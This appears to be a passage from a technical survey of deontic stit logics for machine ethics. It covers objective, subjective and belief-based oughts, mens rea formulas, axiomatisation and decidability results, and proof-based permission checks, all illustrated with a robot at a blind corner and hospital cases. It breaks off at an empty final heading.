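| | Right bet | Wrong bet | No bet |
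|---|---|---|---|
| **First puzzle** | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| **Second puzzle** | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| **Third puzzle** | 10 | 0 | 0 |

In the first puzzle, if the coin lies heads up, betting heads is worth more than either alternative, so α ought to bet heads and therefore ought to gamble. If the coin lies tails up, α ought to bet tails, and so again ought to gamble. Because this covers both cases, K_α⊙[α cstit: α gambles] is true: α knows that it ought to gamble, even though it has no idea which way to bet and could have a sure 5 by not gambling. Horty rejected the Meinong–Chisholm reduction because of a verdict like this one.

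Making no bet is worth a sure 10, which should make the second puzzle easy, but α has no duty to refrain from gambling if the coin lies heads up. Betting heads is then also worth 10, so neither action is dominated. Because α has no such duty in that case, α cannot know of one.

In the third puzzle, the winning bet is the only undominated action whichever way the coin lies, so α knows that it ought to win. But no bet wins in both cases, so the formula ◇K_α[α cstit: α wins] is false, which means that α cannot knowingly do what it knows it ought to do.

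The first puzzle has the same structure as a well-known case about ten miners who are either all in shaft A or all in shaft B. Flood water is rising, and a rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) draws the "slightly terrifying" conclusion that the rescuer would know she ought to block a shaft.

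All three failures depend on the order of events. If the first agent put the coin down at the instant α chose, the coin's two positions would be states, and the dominance ought would work well. It would give α no duty to gamble in the first puzzle, a duty not to bet in the second, and no duty to win in the third. But α has the same information about a hidden coin whether the coin was put down an hour ago or just now. A better ought would compare α's options across both positions of the coin, as the dominance ought does across states. This requires a logic that can identify the same bet at two different moments.

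### Labelling actions by type

An ordinary stit model represents betting heads when the coin lies heads up and betting heads when it lies tails up as two separate sets of histories, with nothing to mark them as the same bet. *Action Types in Stit Semantics* (Horty and Pacuit, 2017) links them by labelling each action with an action type, such as "bet heads". One type can have different results at different moments.

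They then define a new operator, [α kstit: A], for epistemically seeing to something. It is true at m/h if the type of action that α performs there guarantees A at every moment α cannot distinguish from m. When the coin is in plain view, ◇[α kstit: α wins] is true, because α can choose the type that matches what it sees. When the coin is hidden, the formula is false, because each type of bet loses in one of the two positions.

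Horty later based an ought on action types. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen accept that it solves the puzzles, but they object to two of its requirements. The first is that indistinguishability must hold between whole moments, so α cannot tell apart any of the histories that pass through the present moment, even though they differ in what α does. Under the operator K, a robot would therefore never know whether it was braking. The second is that moments α cannot tell apart must offer the same types of action. This is sensible, since α could otherwise distinguish them by checking its options. But types do not appear in the language's formulas, and Ramírez Abarca and Broersen say that stating the requirement takes infinitely many axioms.

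Duijf and colleagues show that a modeller can start from a model with action types, change only the indistinguishability relation, and then remove the types. In the new model, α cannot distinguish two situations only if it could not distinguish them before and it performs the same type of action in both. α now knows what it is doing, and K_α[α cstit: A] is true exactly where [α kstit: A] was true in the old model. The ordinary operators for knowledge and agency can therefore replace the kstit operator.

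The new relation still contains the information that the types carried, so somebody has to decide which situations look alike to an agent that makes a given bet. This is usually straightforward for machines, because a controller issues named commands, and the command "go" is the same whether or not somebody is standing round the corner.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, also let agents know what they are doing, and they distinguish two oughts. The objective ought is Horty's dominance ought, which uses the facts. The subjective ought ranks actions by their results at every moment that the agent cannot rule out. For models with finitely many actions, the 2019 paper defines it as follows:

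- The *epistemic cluster* of an action L at a moment m′ is the set of histories through m′ that α cannot tell from some history in L. If L is "bet heads" with the coin heads up, its cluster at the other moment is "bet heads" with the coin tails up.
- L′ is subjectively at least as good as L if, at every moment α cannot rule out and in every state there, each history in the cluster of L′ has at least the value of each history in the cluster of L.
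- L′ subjectively dominates L if this holds and the reverse does not.
- α subjectively ought to see to A, written ⊙_S[α cstit: A], if every subjectively undominated action guarantees A at every moment α cannot rule out.

In the first puzzle, betting heads or tails is worth 10 if the coin lies that way up and 0 if it doesn't, and not betting is worth 5 either way. None of these options dominates another, so α has no subjective duty to gamble. In the second puzzle, not betting is worth 10 either way, so it dominates both bets, and α subjectively ought not to gamble.

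In the third puzzle, α has no subjective duty to win, since neither bet wins in both positions. It does have a subjective duty to bet, because making no bet is worth 0 in both positions and each bet is worth 10 in one of them. (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen list making no bet among the undominated actions here. By their own definition this is a slip, but it doesn't affect their point about winning.)

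Neither the subjective nor the objective ought implies the other. In the second puzzle α has a subjective but not an objective duty not to gamble, and in the third it has an objective but not a subjective duty to win.

Subjective duties are well suited to guiding a machine because whenever α subjectively ought to see to A, it knows that it has this duty and can knowingly fulfil it. To secure these properties, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen impose two conditions on their models. Situations that α cannot tell apart must offer matching options, and α must know nothing beyond what its own action guarantees. The second condition is strong because it implies that no agent ever knows what another agent is choosing at the same moment. A car may correctly predict from a pedestrian's stride that she will step off the kerb, but in this logic it does not know that she will.

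Under the subjective ought, α in the first puzzle no longer has a duty to gamble, but has no duty to refrain either. The lack of any duty may be tolerable for a small bet, but it is hard to accept in the miners case. Blocking the shaft the miners are in saves all ten, blocking the other saves none, and blocking neither saves nine wherever they are. No option dominates another, so the rescuer has no duty to leave both shafts open, although most people think she ought to. *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'* (Spencer 2021) describes the miners case as one in which an agent subjectively ought to do what they know is objectively wrong. To get this verdict, a logic has to weigh the certain loss of one life against an even chance of losing ten.

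### Oughts based on belief

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* uses probabilities to define a belief-based sense of "ought". A probability function over situations represents each agent's beliefs. To find the expected value of an action, we take every history in the action's clusters, multiply its value by its probability given that the agent performs the action, and add up the results. In the belief-based sense, α ought to see to A if every action with the highest expected value guarantees A at all the moments α cannot rule out. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the rescuer ought to block neither, because blocking one has an expected value of 5 lives and blocking neither has a value of 9.

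The paper's main example comes from the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly to anyone who has eaten recently. The patient ate a full meal an hour before admission, but the doctor doesn't know this because of a mistake in the chart. She gives the anaesthetic and the patient dies. Giving it has value 1 if the patient has fasted and −1 if not, and withholding it has value 0 either way.

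Objectively, the doctor ought to have withheld the anaesthetic. She had no subjective duty either way, because neither action dominates the other across the two possibilities. In the belief-based sense, she ought to have given it, provided she thought it more likely than not that the patient had fasted. The paper treats this belief-based duty, together with her ignorance of the meal, as a good reason to excuse her.

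The probabilities are conditional on the action, so they may differ between actions. This is useful when the action has a real influence, as when a car's speed affects whether a pedestrian steps back. But the logic also allows them to differ when the action has no influence. In a variant of the example, giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it 1 if the patient has fasted, and both are worth 0 if not. Giving it subjectively dominates, but the belief-based duty may still be to withhold it. Suppose the doctor thinks the chance that the patient has fasted is 1 in 10 given that she gives the anaesthetic, and 9 in 10 given that she withholds it. Giving it then has an expected value of 0.2 and withholding it 0.9, although neither action can change whether the patient fasted.

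A robot could make the same error with real data. Suppose its probabilities come from the records of human drivers who took the corner at speed only when the building was empty. Those drivers would rarely have collided with anyone, so taking the corner at speed would look safe. Engineers who use a belief-based ought therefore need to estimate what an action would cause, which is harder than counting what usually accompanies it.

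### The person out of sight

Now suppose that when the robot at the blind corner has to choose, the person has already either stepped out or stopped, and the robot cannot see which. The four outcomes have the same values as before.

The robot has an objective duty to wait in the first case and to go in the second, but it does not know which duty it has. Waiting is better at one of the moments it cannot rule out and going is better at the other, so it has no subjective duty to do either. Similarly, it had no duty to wait when both parties chose at once.

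The belief-based ought does give an answer. Let p be the probability that the person is crossing, and assume that it does not depend on what the robot does. The expected values are:

- Waiting: 8p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 2p
- Going: −100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 110p

Waiting is better when 6 + 2p > 10 − 110p, which simplifies to 112p > 4, or p > 1/28. So the robot ought to wait if the chance of somebody crossing is above about 3.6%.

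The severity of the accident now matters, unlike under dominance. If the collision has a value of −1,000 instead of −100, the robot ought to wait whenever p is above 1/253. Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU), which engineers have applied to machines with learned behaviour, also ranks actions by expected value.

The drawback of using expected value is that it depends on how much worse a collision is than a delay, whereas dominance depends only on the order of the values. With the numbers above, going gains 4 if the person has stopped and loses 108 if the person is crossing. A designer who chooses these numbers treats one collision as equal to 27 needless waits. Few designers would want to defend that ratio in public, but any other choice of values also implies a ratio.

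The designer also needs a value for p, and the robot's duty is only as good as that estimate. Suppose that people cross on one occasion in ten, but a badly calibrated detector puts the chance at one in a thousand. The robot then has a belief-based duty to go, and it fulfils that duty by going. The fault is in its beliefs, since a belief-based duty is defined relative to what the robot believes, whether or not those beliefs are accurate.

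Ranking actions by expected value also leaves little room for discretion. Dominance yields too few duties, but one action nearly always has a higher expected value than the rest, if only by a small margin, and everything it guarantees becomes a duty. If the chance of somebody crossing is 1 in 50, going has an expected value of 7.8 and waiting 6.04, so a robot that waits out of caution violates its duty. A designer who wants to permit caution has to build it into the values or require a minimum margin before a duty arises.

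### Duties that change when somebody passes on information

So far the agents have had to act on the information they had. But an agent can often get more, sometimes from other agents. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) introduces deontic action model logic to calculate how getting new information changes what people ought to do.

The logic starts from a set of possible worlds, each with a number for how desirable it is. Performing an action removes the worlds in which its precondition is false, and the remaining worlds represent the agent's information afterwards. The formula O_i(α | φ) means that agent i ought to do α under the condition φ. It is true if φ holds after α and no other action available to i leads to a higher average desirability over the worlds that i then considers possible. In the miners case, this logic implies that the rescuer ought to block neither shaft,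 as does the belief-based ought.

In Cignarale's second example, Alice and Bethany are colleagues in a hospital, and Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug almost always works, except in patients with a certain allergy, for whom it never works. The second works for 40% of patients, whether or not they have the allergy. This patient has the allergy, and Bethany knows this but Alice does not. From Alice's point of view, the first drug scores 50, the average of 100 and 0, and the second scores 40, so she ought to give the first. If Bethany tells her about the allergy, the first drug's score falls to 0 and Alice ought to give the second.

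Bethany therefore ought to tell Alice about the allergy. The logic expresses this by placing one duty inside another, so that Bethany ought to inform Alice if Alice, once she knows, ought to give the second drug. Stit logics with knowledge can already express that Bethany sees to it that Alice knows something. Cignarale adds a method for computing how the message changes each agent's information and, as a result, each agent's duties. A delivery robot that shares a building with ceiling cameras could be in Alice's position.

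The main weakness is the assumption that all the worlds an agent considers possible are equally likely. Alice has to give the allergy an even chance, however rare it is. If the robot at the corner considers one world where the person is crossing and one where the person has stopped, waiting scores 7 and going scores −45, so the robot always ought to wait. But a modeller could divide "the person has stopped" into 28 worlds, according to where the person is standing. The chance of crossing would then be 1 in 29, just below the threshold, and the robot ought to go. Its duty should not depend on how finely the modeller describes the corridor. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which would remove the problem.

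The logic has two further limits that matter for machines acting among people. It leaves out simultaneous actions, so it can represent the hidden person example but not the original corner example, where both parties choose at once. Also, if two actions tie for the highest score, the agent ought to do each of them, although it cannot do both. In stit logic, the agent would be obliged only to bring about what the two actions have in common.

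One axiom also needs repair, because it makes "i ought to do α under the condition ¬φ" equivalent to "i can do α, and it is false that i ought to do α under the condition φ". For an action that isn't the best available, such as blocking shaft A, the second statement is true whatever φ is, but the first is false. Adding "and α has the highest score" to the second statement makes the two statements equivalent.

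### What the robot knew when it went

Criminal courts also consider what an agent knew, though after the event. Most legal systems require both a forbidden act and a guilty mind, or *mens rea*. American law distinguishes, in decreasing order of blame, between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. Under strict liability, the person's state of mind is irrelevant. Broersen expresses several of these categories as stit formulas, but leaves out purpose because his logic has no operator for intentions.

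The formulas use Anderson and Kanger's violation constant V and a new stit operator, [a xstit]A, which means that a's action guarantees A at the next moment. Each kind of obligation to ensure A has the form □(failure → [a xstit]V), so that an agent who fails sees to a violation. The kinds differ in what counts as failure:

- Under strict liability, the agent fails if its action does not guarantee A: ¬[a xstit]A. In a weaker version it fails only if it guarantees the opposite: [a xstit]¬A.
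- For recklessness, the agent fails if it does not knowingly ensure A: ¬K_a[a xstit]A.
- For a knowing violation, the agent fails only if it knowingly ensures the opposite: K_a[a xstit]¬A.
- Broersen places one more formula between the last two. The agent fails if it knows that its action does not guarantee A: K_a¬[a xstit]A.

We can apply these to a robot that has to ensure there is no collision, does not see the person, and goes. The table shows whether the robot has committed a violation in three cases. In the first two, the person has already stepped out or stopped. In the third, the robot and the person choose at the same moment, as in the original example.

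| Kind of obligation | Person already crossing | Person already stopped | Both choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Strict liability, weaker version** | Yes | No | No |
| **Recklessness** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Between recklessness and knowing** | No | No | Yes |
| **Knowing violation** | No | No | No |

The robot has the same information and does the same thing in the first two columns, which differ only in luck. Under strict liability, it commits a violation only if somebody is there. Under the recklessness formula, it commits one in both cases, because it goes without knowing that the way is clear. An engineer who wants to correct dangerous behaviour before anybody gets hurt should test for recklessness, since a test for strict liability would pass every lucky run.

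In the third column, the robot knows that going does not rule out a collision, because the person is still free to cross. It therefore violates the intermediate formula even if the person stops. In the first column, the robot cannot tell whether going guarantees a collision or safety. It does not *know* that going fails to guarantee safety, so it does not violate the formula. It seems odd that the robot should avoid a violation just because the person moved first. The recklessness formula avoids this problem and fits the case of the unseen person better.

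The robot does not commit a knowing violation in any of the three cases, since that would require it to see the person in its path and go anyway. In *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) illustrate the difference that knowledge makes with a bomb squad example. Luther cuts the red wire of a bomb and it explodes. In one version he does not know that the red wire is the wrong one, and in the other he has found out and is secretly working for the terrorists. His action and its result are the same in both versions, but he knowingly sets off the bomb only in the second.

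They also separate what an agent knows before it chooses, what it knows after it chooses but before it learns the others' choices, and what it knows after everyone has acted. After the crash, the robot's sensors may record exactly where the person was. An investigator applying Broersen's formulas therefore needs a log of what the robot could distinguish when it went.

A serious drawback of the recklessness formula is that it cannot excuse an honest mistake. Whatever an agent knows is true, so an agent whose action does not guarantee safety cannot know that it does. Every violation under strict liability is therefore also a violation under the recklessness formula. Broersen considers this desirable, because a duty to ensure something knowingly should imply a duty to ensure it. But the doctor who trusted the chart then counts as reckless, and so does a robot whose well-tested sensor reported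 an empty corridor. Distinguishing them from agents who ignored an obvious risk requires the probabilities of the belief-based logic, or something like them.

A negligent person is unaware of a danger that a reasonable person would have noticed. Broersen groups negligence with strict liability because in both cases it does not matter what the agent actually knew. The difference between the two matters for robots, because a robot may fail to see somebody whom any properly equipped robot would have seen. One could express negligence by evaluating the recklessness formula with the indistinguishability relation of a properly equipped robot in place of the actual robot's. Somebody would then have to decide which sensors a robot in a public corridor ought to have, and that duty falls on the people who build and operate it.

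## Theorems about proof, decidability and duties over time

The definitions of duty so far apply to a model that specifies every choice and history. A robot often has only a list of facts and instructions, which many different models could fit. It needs rules of inference to work out which duties follow from the list, and logicians can prove in advance how far it can rely on those rules.

Rules are sound if every formula they prove is true in all models of the intended kind. A robot with sound rules never derives a false duty from true premises. Rules are complete if they prove every formula that is true in all those models, so a robot with complete rules can derive every duty that follows from its premises. A logic is decidable if some procedure can determine in finite time, for any formula, whether it is true in all those models.

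A complete logic may still be undecidable. A program can list all the theorems, so a robot checking whether a duty follows from the premises will eventually find out if it does, but will wait for ever if it doesn't. Logicians often solve this problem by proving the finite model property, which means that any formula false in some model is false in some finite model. A second program can then search the finite models for a counterexample, and one of the two programs must eventually succeed.

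### Axioms for the dominance ought

Yuko Murakami published sound and complete axioms for Horty's dominance ought in 2004. According to van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, this work, which also proved the logic decidable, contained the first technical results about it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen include axioms for the same ought in their own system. With [α]A short for [α cstit: A] and O_αA short for ⊙[α cstit: A], they are the usual axioms for □ and [α] as necessity operators, together with these:

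- O_α(A → B) → (O_αA → O_αB)
- □A → ([α]A ∧ O_αA), which makes everything settled a duty
- □O_αA ∨ □¬O_αA, so an agent's present duties are themselves settled
- O_αA → O_α[α]A, so what α ought to see to includes α's own seeing to it
- O_αA → ◇[α]A, which is "ought implies can"
- (◇[α]A ∧ ◇[β]B) → ◇([α]A ∧ [β]B), and likewise for more agents, which expresses independence

Other authors have varied the language. Khaitovich (2022), in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic*, axiomatised a small part that covers only what agents are able to ensure. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, added time. The main results are:

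| What the language covers | Complete axioms | Decidable | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual choice** | Yes | Yes | NP-complete for one agent, NEXPTIME-complete for several |
| **Choice and the dominance ought** | Yes | Yes | At least as hard as choice alone |
| **Choice, knowledge, objective and subjective oughts** | Yes, for models with two value functions | Not shown by the completeness proof | Unknown |
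| **Choice and duty in discrete time** | Yes | Yes | At most 2-EXPSPACE |
| **Choice by every group** | No finite set | No | None |

Any algorithm for a NEXPTIME-complete problem takes at least exponential time in the worst case. The 2-EXPSPACE bound allows worst-case memory use to grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. A robot's questions may be short and easy, but no one can guarantee a quick answer to all of them.

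Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove completeness for a logic of objective and subjective oughts, but they use models with two value functions, one for each ought, while Horty's models have only one. They admit that using two has no philosophical grounding. The axioms are sound but not complete for models with a single value function. The missing principle is that an agent never has both a subjective duty to see to A and an objective duty to see to not-A.

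The principle holds when there are finitely many actions. If an action is undominated on the facts, any action that is subjectively at least as good must also be at least as good on the facts, because the actual moment is among those the agent cannot rule out. So some action is undominated in both senses, and it cannot guarantee both A and not-A. But the two duties can clash in models with two value functions that rank the actions in opposite orders. Everything the axioms prove is also true in those models, so the axioms cannot prove that a clash is impossible. Adding the principle as an axiom would fix this omission, though there may be others.

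Groups are a more serious obstacle. The two drivers on the one-lane road had a duty only as a pair, so a logic for traffic should cover groups as well as individuals. But Andreas Herzig and François Schwarzentruber showed in 2008 that stit logic with an operator for every group is undecidable and has no finite, complete set of axioms. Van Berkel's thesis leaves groups aside, and Rong and Ding have a group operator only for all the agents together. Both of the 2008 results concern what is true in all models, and a computer can still find the drivers' joint duty in a single finite model by comparing their joint actions.

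### Searching for a proof or a counterexample

*Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives an algorithm for the dominance ought that returns either a proof or a counter-model. The algorithm's rules come from Lyon's dissertation, *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021).

The algorithm searches for a stit model in which the formula is false. It starts with one history on which the formula is false and derives what else must be true or false, adding histories when the formula or the definition of a stit model requires them. If every attempt to build such a model makes some statement both true and false on the same history, the record of the attempts is a proof of the formula. If an attempt ends with nothing more to add and without such a contradiction, its histories form a finite counter-model.

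The hard part is ensuring that the search stops. For example, when each agent has at most two actions, a simple search may never finish on the formula ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, "agent 1 can ensure p or agent 2 can ensure q". One history with p and q both false is enough to refute the formula, but the search can keep adding histories for agent 1 and agent 2 in turn. Lyon and van Berkel found this fault in an earlier procedure for stit without duties. Their algorithm avoids it by checking for loops and reusing an earlier history when a new one would only repeat it.

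In an example that illustrates the method, Yara has promised to return a hammer to Kai before noon, and walking would get her there in time. It does not follow that she ought to walk. The algorithm shows this by returning a counter-model with four histories. In the only history that is acceptable for her, she arrives in time without walking. If the premises also state that walking is the only way to arrive in time, the algorithm returns a proof that she ought to walk. In both cases, anyone who can read the output can check the reason for the answer.

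Lyon and van Berkel also use the algorithm to check whether a planned choice complies with an agent's duties. The choice passes if no duty to the contrary follows from the premises. Suppose the rules of a building give the robot at the blind corner a duty to prevent a collision, O_r¬C, and the robot is considering whether to go. Its premises include the fact that going does not guarantee safety, □(go → ¬[r]¬C). Then:

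1. O_r¬C implies O_r[r]¬C, by the fourth axiom in the list.
2. The fact about going can be rewritten as □([r]¬C → ¬go), and the second axiom makes it a duty: O_r([r]¬C → ¬go).
3. The first axiom then yields O_r¬go, so going does not comply.

If the programmer leaves out the fact about going, the proof that going is forbidden fails, and going passes the check. A pass therefore means only that the robot's premises do not imply that the choice is forbidden, so a robot with fewer facts will pass more often. It would be safer to require a proof that the choice guarantees what the duty demands.

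A third check looks for duties that an agent cannot fulfil together. Yara has also promised to collect a parcel from a post office that closes at noon, and she can't keep both promises. The algorithm proves a contradiction from these premises. This is a useful warning to whoever wrote the premises, but it does not help Yara decide which promise to break, because the logic cannot represent a real conflict between one agent's duties.

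Lyon and van Berkel had not yet implemented the algorithm as a theorem prover. They accept that such methods may be too slow for real-time decisions and that the proofs serve as explanations for experts rather than lay people. The most natural use is at the design stage, when engineers can wait for an answer and correct the premises.

### Duties without values

None of the axioms mentions the values of histories, and Lyon and van Berkel leave values out of their models too. Instead, each agent has at least one acceptable action, and O_αA is true if every acceptable action of α guarantees A.

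For a single moment with finitely many actions, this change does not affect which formulas are valid, so the size of a loss makes no difference here either. To turn a model with values into one with acceptable actions, we count exactly the undominated actions as acceptable. To go the other way, we let the value of a history be the number of agents who act acceptably in it. Acting acceptably then raises the value by one whatever the other agents do, so an agent's acceptable actions are exactly its undominated ones.

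Leaving out values also makes some duties easier to state. In an example from Lyon and van Berkel, Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other in Britain, and each can keep left or right. They collide unless both keep left or both keep right. A modeller can express the traffic law by making "left" the only acceptable action for each.

If the duties had to come from values, Jade's keeping left would have to be at least as good as her keeping right whatever Kai does. When Kai keeps right, a collision would have to be at least as good as passing safely on the wrong side. So although some assignment of values always gives the right duties, it may be one that nobody would defend as a measure of what is good. When a duty comes from a convention, it is more honest to write the duty down directly.

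### Three readings of "ought implies can"

Models without values also make it possible to vary what "can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* distinguishes ten versions of "ought implies can". In its most general models, each agent has a set of ideal histories, O_αA means that A holds on all of them, and the ideal histories may lie outside the present moment. Extra conditions then give the stronger readings. Three of the ten lead to very different duties for a robot:

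- *Logical possibility*, O_αA → ¬O_α¬A. An agent's duties must not contradict each other, but it may be unable to fulfil them. Suppose a robot's battery dies while it is blocking a fire exit. It can still have a duty to keep the exit clear, and it is violating that duty. The only condition needed is that some history is ideal.
- *Ability*, O_αA → ◇[α]A. The agent must have an action that guarantees A. The stranded robot no longer has a duty to clear the exit. The robot at the blind corner can have a duty to prevent a collision, because waiting guarantees that there is none. It cannot have a duty to ensure that it gets round both promptly and safely, since that depends on the person. This reading holds if every ideal history is open at the moment and at least one whole action consists of ideal histories.
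- *Control*, O_αA → (◇[α]A ∧ ◇[α]¬A). The agent must be able to ensure A and also able to ensure its opposite. At the corner, the robot cannot ensure a collision because the person may stop, so it has no duty to prevent one.

The control reading is clearly wrong for machines that share space with people. Most duties of care are duties to prevent harm that the machine cannot be certain of preventing, and this reading would remove all of these duties. It is better to require, as before, only that the agent can fulfil the duty and that the duty can be violated, which keeps the duty to prevent a collision.

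The choice between logical possibility and ability depends on the purpose. A duty that a robot cannot fulfil is of little use when it is choosing its next action, but a system that monitors the building should report the blocked exit. The weaker reading also answers Shea-Blymyer's objection about the cottage that must have no fence but cannot avoid having one. If the ideal histories lie outside the moment, the ban on fences remains in force and the fence counts as a violation.

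### What happens to a duty at the next moment

Suppose a robot now has a duty to be stationary in one second, because a door is about to open. Does it follow that in one second it will have a duty to be stationary? The principle would be O_αXA → XO_αA, where XA means "A holds at the next moment".

A duty about the next moment can lapse when the robot disobeys it. Suppose braking has value 10 and makes the robot stationary at the next moment, while rolling on has value 0 or 5 and leaves it moving. Braking dominates, so O_rX(stationary) is true. If the robot rolls on, it is moving at the next moment on every history still open. No action can make it stationary at that same moment and, since "ought" implies "can", it then has no duty to be stationary. It may have a new duty to brake, but nothing in the model records that it missed the earlier deadline.

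Shea-Blymyer and Abbas repair the principle by adding that the agent acts optimally, meaning that its present action is undominated. The repaired version is valid, but for a disappointing reason. If α ought to see to XA and performs an undominated action, that action guarantees XA. Every history through the next moment belongs to the action α has just performed, because agents cannot choose between undivided histories. So A is true on all of them and is already settled. The second axiom then makes it a duty, just as it makes yesterday's rain one. (Their printed proof omits this step, though they use the same fact in a later proof.)

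This argument does not use the original duty, so any agent that guarantees XA, for good reasons or bad, will have a "duty" to see to A at the next moment. If we count only duties that the agent could still violate, the repaired principle fails whenever its premises are true. For example, the robot that brakes is stationary a second later, so it can no longer violate a duty to be stationary at that moment.

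The same problem affects their pattern for a duty to bring something about eventually. Under this pattern, an agent who has acted optimally still ought to bring the thing about at the next moment if it has not happened yet. But the optimal action already guaranteed it would happen eventually, whatever the agent does next.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want to capture a more useful kind of persistence. If I ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow and I don't go today, I ought to go tomorrow. Their lemma for this case does not require the agent to act optimally, but it applies only to models in which, whenever the agent rules out the first option and can still ensure the second, all its optimal actions at the next moment ensure the second. The conclusion follows from this condition even without the original duty, so the lemma describes models in which such duties persist without explaining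 why they do.

Values can sometimes explain why a duty to visit today or tomorrow becomes a duty to visit tomorrow if I don't go today. Suppose a visit on either day is worth 10 and no visit is worth 0. Going today dominates staying at home, because if I stay at home I may not go tomorrow either. So I ought to go today, and if I don't, I ought to go tomorrow, based on the values of the options I have then. But the original duty let me choose either day, whereas on this account I already violate a duty by waiting until tomorrow.

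If a visit tomorrow is worth 11, neither option dominates today, and I have no duty now even to make sure I go on one of the two days. Comparing whole strategies, as Horty does for Professor Procrastinate, would avoid this result. We need the same comparison for a robot that has to recharge at some point during its shift.

### Discrete time and legal power

Temporal operators let us state duties over time within the logic. Van Berkel's thesis contains what he describes as the first complete axioms for deontic stit logic with time. Rong and Ding solve a related problem that two other logicians had raised about discrete time, and they add duties. Their language includes the operator X and an "until" operator. They prove that their axioms are sound and complete and that the logic is decidable.

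Their models are interpreted systems, which computer scientists also use to study knowledge and time. An interpreted system is a set of histories, each divided into stages 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each stage, the model specifies which histories share the same past, in which of those an agent performs the same action, and which actions are acceptable for the agent. The model does not assign values to histories.

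One of the axioms is [Agt]XA → X□A, where Agt is the group of all agents. It means that whatever the agents together ensure for the next stage will be settled by then. With this axiom, one can prove [α]XA → XO_αA within the logic, and this formula makes the repaired principle empty.

Rong and Ding state that their logic does not account for how norms persist or lapse. They suggest that a better logic may need to represent rights as tokens that agents keep by default and can pass to each other.

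The logic does add a way to write duties that last until some event. For example, a borrower may have to pay interest every year until they repay the loan, and a robot may have to move slowly until the last visitor has left the ward. The operator also requires the event to happen, so if a visitor stays for ever, the formula is false even though the robot always had the duty. A designer who doesn't want to assume that everyone leaves needs a weaker version, which the language can define.

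The logic can also express what the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld called a power, the ability to change somebody's legal position. Rong and Ding approximate it by ◇[a]XA, where A describes a duty. If b has offered to sell a phone, a can accept, which ensures that at the next stage a ought to pay and b ought to hand over the phone. Similarly, a nurse may be able to press a button that gives a robot a duty to come to a bedside. The X is essential because present duties are already settled, so nobody can change them by acting now.

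Rong and Ding acknowledge that the formula covers physical rather than legal ability. An intruder who reaches the button also satisfies it. They suggest a second formula, which states that a certain kind of act always creates the duty. A designer could use this to specify that only a press by authorised staff creates the duty.

Interpreted systems can also leave out histories that complete trees must include, which matters for open-ended duties. An interpreted system may contain a history where the robot recharges after one day, another where it recharges after two, and so on without limit, but no history where it never recharges. It is then settled that the robot will recharge, even though it can always put this off for another day. A complete tree would also include the history where it never recharges. Rong and Ding leave open which kind of model suits reasoning about duties, but an engineer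 who wants to rule out endless postponement should prove that the controller avoids it rather than assume so by choosing a model that omits that history.

### What the axioms leave open

A proof can show that a duty follows from certain premises, and the main risk lies in the premises. If a robot's premises are all facts, with no duties among them, we can take any model of those facts and make every action acceptable without making the facts false. The robot then has a duty to see to a factual matter only if that matter is settled. Sound rules therefore cannot use facts alone to derive a duty that the robot could fail to meet. Somebody has to supply at least one duty, or a ranking from which duties follow.

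The axioms hardly restrict which actions a designer can count as acceptable. If the designer makes "go" the only acceptable action at the blind corner, every axiom remains true and the robot can prove that it ought to go. Completeness means that the axioms capture everything that follows from a definition of duty, but McNamara objected to the definition itself. Sound and complete axioms for the dominance ought yield exactly the duties that follow from its definition, so they still leave out the duty to wait.

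A theorem cannot show that a model fits the world. Suppose engineers state that each of two robots can ensure that it occupies a particular patch of floor, and that they cannot both be there at once. These reasonable-sounding premises are inconsistent, because the independence axiom implies that both robots could occupy the patch together. Every duty then follows from them. A consistency check would find this error, but it would not find a false premise that is consistent with the rest. For example, the engineers might assume that nobody walks into a stationary robot, when a running child could hit one.

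## Machine-checked proofs about the duties of robots

A robot can use rules of inference only if a computer can apply them. Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello took a first step in 2005, when they encoded rules for Horty's dominance ought in Athena, a system in which people write proofs and a computer checks each step. According to Lyon and van Berkel, this work did not guarantee that a search for a proof would stop, did not construct explicit proofs, and could not explain a failed search.

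Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* that robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic".

### Acting only on a proof of permission

Under this proposal, people choose an ethical code and write it in a deontic logic. They add general truths, such as those about the order of events in time, and particular facts, such as the floor plan of the hospital where the robot works. Every meaningful action the robot takes must have a proof from these premises that it is permitted. If the automated search can't settle whether an action is permitted, the robot suspends its behaviour and human overseers work out the answer with an interactive prover. The proofs use natural deduction, which resembles the way people reason from suppositions, so that the overseers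 can follow them.

Bringsjord and his co-authors argue that proof is a better basis for trust than testing. A robot that passes a thousand trials may still fail the next one, whereas a proof covers every case that fits its premises.

Lyon and van Berkel's compliance check looks for a proof that an action is prohibited, so a robot with too few premises will miss some prohibitions and act too often. Requiring a proof that the action is permitted would make such a robot stop too often instead, which is usually safer.

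But a proof that an action is permitted is only as good as the definition of permission it uses. At the blind corner, going is undominated, so the dominance ought permits it. A robot that knew the values of the four histories could correctly prove that it may go, and then hit somebody.

### Two robots in intensive care

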